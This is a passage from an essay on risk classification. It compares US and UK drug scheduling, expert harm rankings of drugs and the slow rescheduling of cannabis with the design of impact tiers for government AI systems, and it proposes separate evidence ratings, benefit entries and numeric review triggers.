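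A busy pharmacist who reads a page of text about a drug still has to sort it by risk to make a decision. The FDA was right that the letters misled people, but it replaced them without testing whether doctors decide better with the summaries. In a simple trial, researchers could give doctors the same cases with a letter, a summary, or a summary with separate ratings for risk and quality of evidence, and compare their decisions with those of specialists. A government that plans to replace AI tiers with narrative reports should run a similar trial first.

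### Who decides how illegal a drug is

The US Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs into five schedules, of which Schedule I is the strictest. A drug belongs in Schedule I if it has a high potential for abuse, no accepted medical use in the US, and no accepted safety even under medical supervision. Schedule II drugs also have a high potential for abuse and can cause severe dependence, but they have an accepted medical use. Drugs in Schedules III to V have an accepted medical use and progressively less potential for abuse and dependence.

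Like the letter X, Schedule I reflects both danger and a lack of benefit. Cocaine is in Schedule II because doctors use it as a local anaesthetic, while LSD is in Schedule I. This difference does not show that LSD is more dangerous than cocaine.

The UK sets the penalties for a drug separately from the rules on its medical use. Under the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971, a drug's class determines the maximum penalties, which for possession are seven years in prison for Class A, five for Class B and two for Class C. Separate regulations determine who may prescribe and store it. British doctors can therefore prescribe heroin for severe pain, even though it is in Class A. In the US, heroin is in Schedule I, and doctors can't prescribe it.

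In the US, Congress can schedule a drug directly. Otherwise the attorney general delegates the decision to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which acts after the health department has evaluated the science. In the UK, ministers must consult the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, and Parliament must approve any change, but neither has to follow the council's advice. In 2009 the government moved cannabis from Class C back to Class B against the council's advice. Later that year it dismissed the council's chair, the psychiatrist David Nutt, who had publicly criticised its drug policy.

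The American and British drug schedules both leave out alcohol and tobacco, the two drugs that kill the most people, so they would be an incomplete guide to risk even if they ranked other drugs well. The American law excludes the two by name, and the British government has never added them to its list.

### Scoring the harms of 20 drugs

Nutt, King and colleagues (2007), in *Development of a Rational Scale to Assess the Harm of Drugs of Potential Misuse*, asked experts to score 20 drugs from 0 to 3 on nine kinds of harm. Three were physical harms, three concerned dependence, and three were harms to society, such as health care costs. Each drug's overall score was a simple average, so every kind of harm had the same weight.

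Nutt, King and Phillips (2010) used a more careful method in *Drug Harms in the UK*. At a one-day workshop, experts scored a partly different set of 20 drugs on 16 criteria. Nine criteria covered harm to the user, including death, dependence and the loss of relationships, and the other seven covered harm to others, including injury, crime and economic cost.

The experts gave the most harmful drug on each criterion 100 points, with 0 meaning no harm. They then weighted each criterion by judging how much the difference between 0 and 100 mattered compared with the other criteria. If even the most harmful drug did little damage on a criterion, that criterion got a small weight, however serious it sounded. Economic cost got the largest weight, about 13% of the total, and harm to others got just over half. Designers of AI questionnaires could use the same method, and they would at least have to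 explain why one question is worth up to four points and another only two.

| Drug | UK class in 2010 | US schedule in 2010 | Rank among 20 drugs (2007) | Harm score out of 100 (2010) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | None | None | 5 | 72 |
| Heroin | A | I | 1 | 55 |
| Cocaine (powder only in 2010) | A | II | 2 | 27 |
| Tobacco | None | None | 9 | 26 |
| Cannabis | B | I | 11 | 20 |
| Ecstasy | A | I | 18 | 9 |
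| LSD | A | I | 14 | 7 |

Drugs' harm scores were almost unrelated to their British legal classes. In 2007, Class A included three of the eight drugs scored most harmful and three of the eight scored least harmful. In 2010, the correlation between score and class was 0.04.

The top of the 2010 ranking doesn't depend much on the exact weights. Alcohol got 26 points for harm to users and 46 for harm to others, while crack cocaine got 37 and 17. Harm to users had about 46% of the weight, and crack would overtake alcohol only if that share rose to about 69%.

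That makes the result robust to changes in the weights, but the scores are still the judgements of a small group. A later panel of European experts, in a study that Nutt co-wrote, produced a very similar ranking. As with AI assessors, agreement among experts who have read the same research shows that their judgements are reliable but does not show that they are valid.

### The case against a single ranking

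Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson (2011) rejected ranking drugs by overall harm in *Basing Drug Scheduling Decisions on Scientific Ranking of Harmfulness*. They argued that harms as different as an overdose and a burglary have no natural common unit, so science can't add them into a single total. People also often take several drugs at once, and the drugs interact, so some deaths can't be attributed to any one drug. They argued that even a perfect ranking wouldn't determine which laws a government should pass.

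The last objection matters most to anyone who designs tiers. A government that restricts a drug wants to know how much harm the restriction will prevent and what harm it will cause. People may keep using a very harmful drug under any law, so that a ban might only add prison sentences and dirty needles, while a milder drug might be easy to keep off the market. The harm that experts observe also depends on the laws already in force. Part of heroin's harm comes from its illegal sale, and part of alcohol's comes from how easy it is to buy in supermarkets. The same problem arises when a regulator ranks AI systems by harms that existing safeguards have already reduced.

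Readers of a single score can also confuse total harm with harm per person. Alcohol scored 46 for harm to others and heroin 21, but far more people drink than use heroin. If Britain had 40 million drinkers and 300,000 heroin users, the average heroin user would do about 60 times as much harm to others as the average drinker. A minister setting a health budget would care about the total, but a parent would care more about the harm per user.

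Nutt called his reply *Let Not the Best Be the Enemy of the Good*. Governments already rank drugs when they sort them into classes, and their reasons are often obscure. Critics can find and correct the flaws in an explicit score. Fischer and Kendall, who also replied, accepted that the scales needed improvement but thought science with limitations was a better basis for policy than no science.

Both sides can be right because they are answering different questions. The scores are strong evidence against the claim that the British classes reflect harm, but they are a poor basis for a rule that automatically places a drug with a score of 50 in Class A. Impact tiers for AI usually contain this kind of rule, so the objections of Caulkins and colleagues apply more strongly to them than to a ranking that only informs a debate.

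### Cannabis after 56 years

US cannabis policy shows how long a category can outlast the evidence for it.

| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1970 | Congress put cannabis in Schedule I |
| 1972 | Campaigners petitioned the government to move it |
| 1988 | A DEA judge recommended Schedule II after long hearings |
| 1989 | The head of the DEA rejected the recommendation |
| 1999 | The DEA moved capsules of THC, the main active ingredient of cannabis, to Schedule III |
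| 2016 | The DEA rejected two more petitions to move cannabis itself |
| 2023 | The health department recommended Schedule III |
| 2024 | The Justice Department proposed the move |

For decades, the law treated cannabis as having no accepted medical use while doctors prescribed its main ingredient. To accept a medical use, the DEA required good clinical trials of the plant itself, and there were few. Schedule I made such trials harder to run, so the category helped preserve the lack of evidence that justified it.

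In 2023 the health department had new evidence on cannabis, but it also adopted an easier test of accepted medical use, based on widespread use by clinicians under state programmes and credible scientific support for at least one use. Law360's *Marijuana Rescheduling Critics Assail Government's Standard* reports that opponents attacked the new test at the hearing in 2026, and that a DEA lawyer answered that they couldn't use an agency hearing to challenge it. It is open to question whether cannabis moved because officials learned more about it or because the test became easier.

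President Trump ordered action in December 2025, and in April 2026 the Justice Department (2026) moved FDA-approved cannabis products and medical cannabis covered by a qualifying state licence to Schedule III. It used a power to carry out a drug treaty, and opened a separate hearing on the rest. The same plant can therefore be in Schedule III if it comes from a licensed medical supplier and in Schedule I if it doesn't. That is reasonable if the licence brings better controls, but it means the schedule depends on who supplies the drug as well as on the drug itself.

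By 30 October, the DEA had begun approving more than 900 medical dispensaries (Zimmermann, 2026, *DEA begins granting federal approval to over 900 medical marijuana dispensaries*). Less than a month later, a court blocked DEA restrictions on medical cannabis (Angell, 2026, *Court blocks DEA medical cannabis restrictions*).

The broader move has gone more slowly. The hearing began on 29 June, and the DEA's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking (NPRM)* web page has transcripts for 11 days of it. The judge then paused the case at the request of three opponents of the move, according to NORML's *Judge Temporarily Stays Marijuana Rescheduling Proceedings* (2026). NORML campaigns for legal cannabis and complains that the DEA kept it and similar groups out of the hearing.

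The opponents wanted to give evidence on a new report in which the Government Accountability Office had questioned the roles of the DEA and the FDA in scheduling. On 22 October, NORML's *Judge Denies Opponents' Request To Reopen Rescheduling Hearing* (2026) reported that the judge had refused to reopen the hearing but would accept more written arguments. The parties filed their final briefs in early November, and the judge had yet to make a recommendation (Angell, 2026, *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing*). Cannabis without FDA approval or a qualifying medical licence was still in Schedule I, where Congress had put it 56 years earlier.

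Some of this delay has a purpose. Hearings let people challenge bad evidence, and the law would be hard to follow if a regulator moved drugs between categories every year. But nothing in the process required anyone to review a drug's category at a fixed time, and the quick progress in early 2026 came from a president's order.

### Separate boxes for separate questions

An AI scheme can avoid the trouble with category C by recording the quality of the evidence next to the tier, so that "Level II, from the team's own estimate" and "Level II, from a check of 5,000 decisions" are different entries. If a team doesn't know an important answer, the system could get a provisional tier with stricter safeguards and a deadline for finding out. The deadline is essential because, if most systems are unknown, as most drugs were, keeping them all under strict safeguards would defeat the purpose of having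 tiers. Without a deadline, the answers would take as long to arrive as Adam and colleagues found they did for drugs.

Benefit also needs its own entry, separate from risk. A government may accept a risky model that finds cancers early and reject an equally risky one that saves a little paperwork, but both belong in the same risk tier. Canada's questionnaire doesn't fully separate risk from benefit. For example, the employment insurance model got risk points because service would be late or inefficient without it, which is a benefit of the model.

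Politics can't be kept out of risk tiers, and in a democracy ministers should be able to overrule experts. They can do it openly if the scheme publishes the tier the evidence supports, the tier the minister chose, and the reason for the difference. British ministers' reversal on cannabis was easy to criticise because the advisory council had published its own view.

The trigger for revising a tier should be a number or a date, so that a review starts without anyone having to decide it is needed. Suppose a department expects a benefits model to get 2% of decisions wrong, and staff re-check a random 400 decisions each month. They would expect to find eight errors. If 16 or more errors triggered a new assessment, false alarms would occur in fewer than 1% of months. If the true error rate rose to 5%, the rule would trigger a new assessment in the first month about 85% of the time.

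Evidence about AI also ages faster than evidence about drugs. A molecule doesn't change, so a finding about its effect on a fetus is still useful 27 years later, whereas a department may replace a model within months. However, a department can test a new model on last year's files without affecting anyone, while researchers can't ethically give an untested drug to pregnant women. Teams could therefore measure, before launch, many of the AI risks they now record as unknown.

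The case for keeping benefit out of the risk tier is also stronger for AI than for drugs. A pregnant woman who weighs a drug's benefit against its danger usually cares about both her own health and the baby's. A department that weighs a model's savings against its errors keeps the savings, while claimants bear most of the errors.
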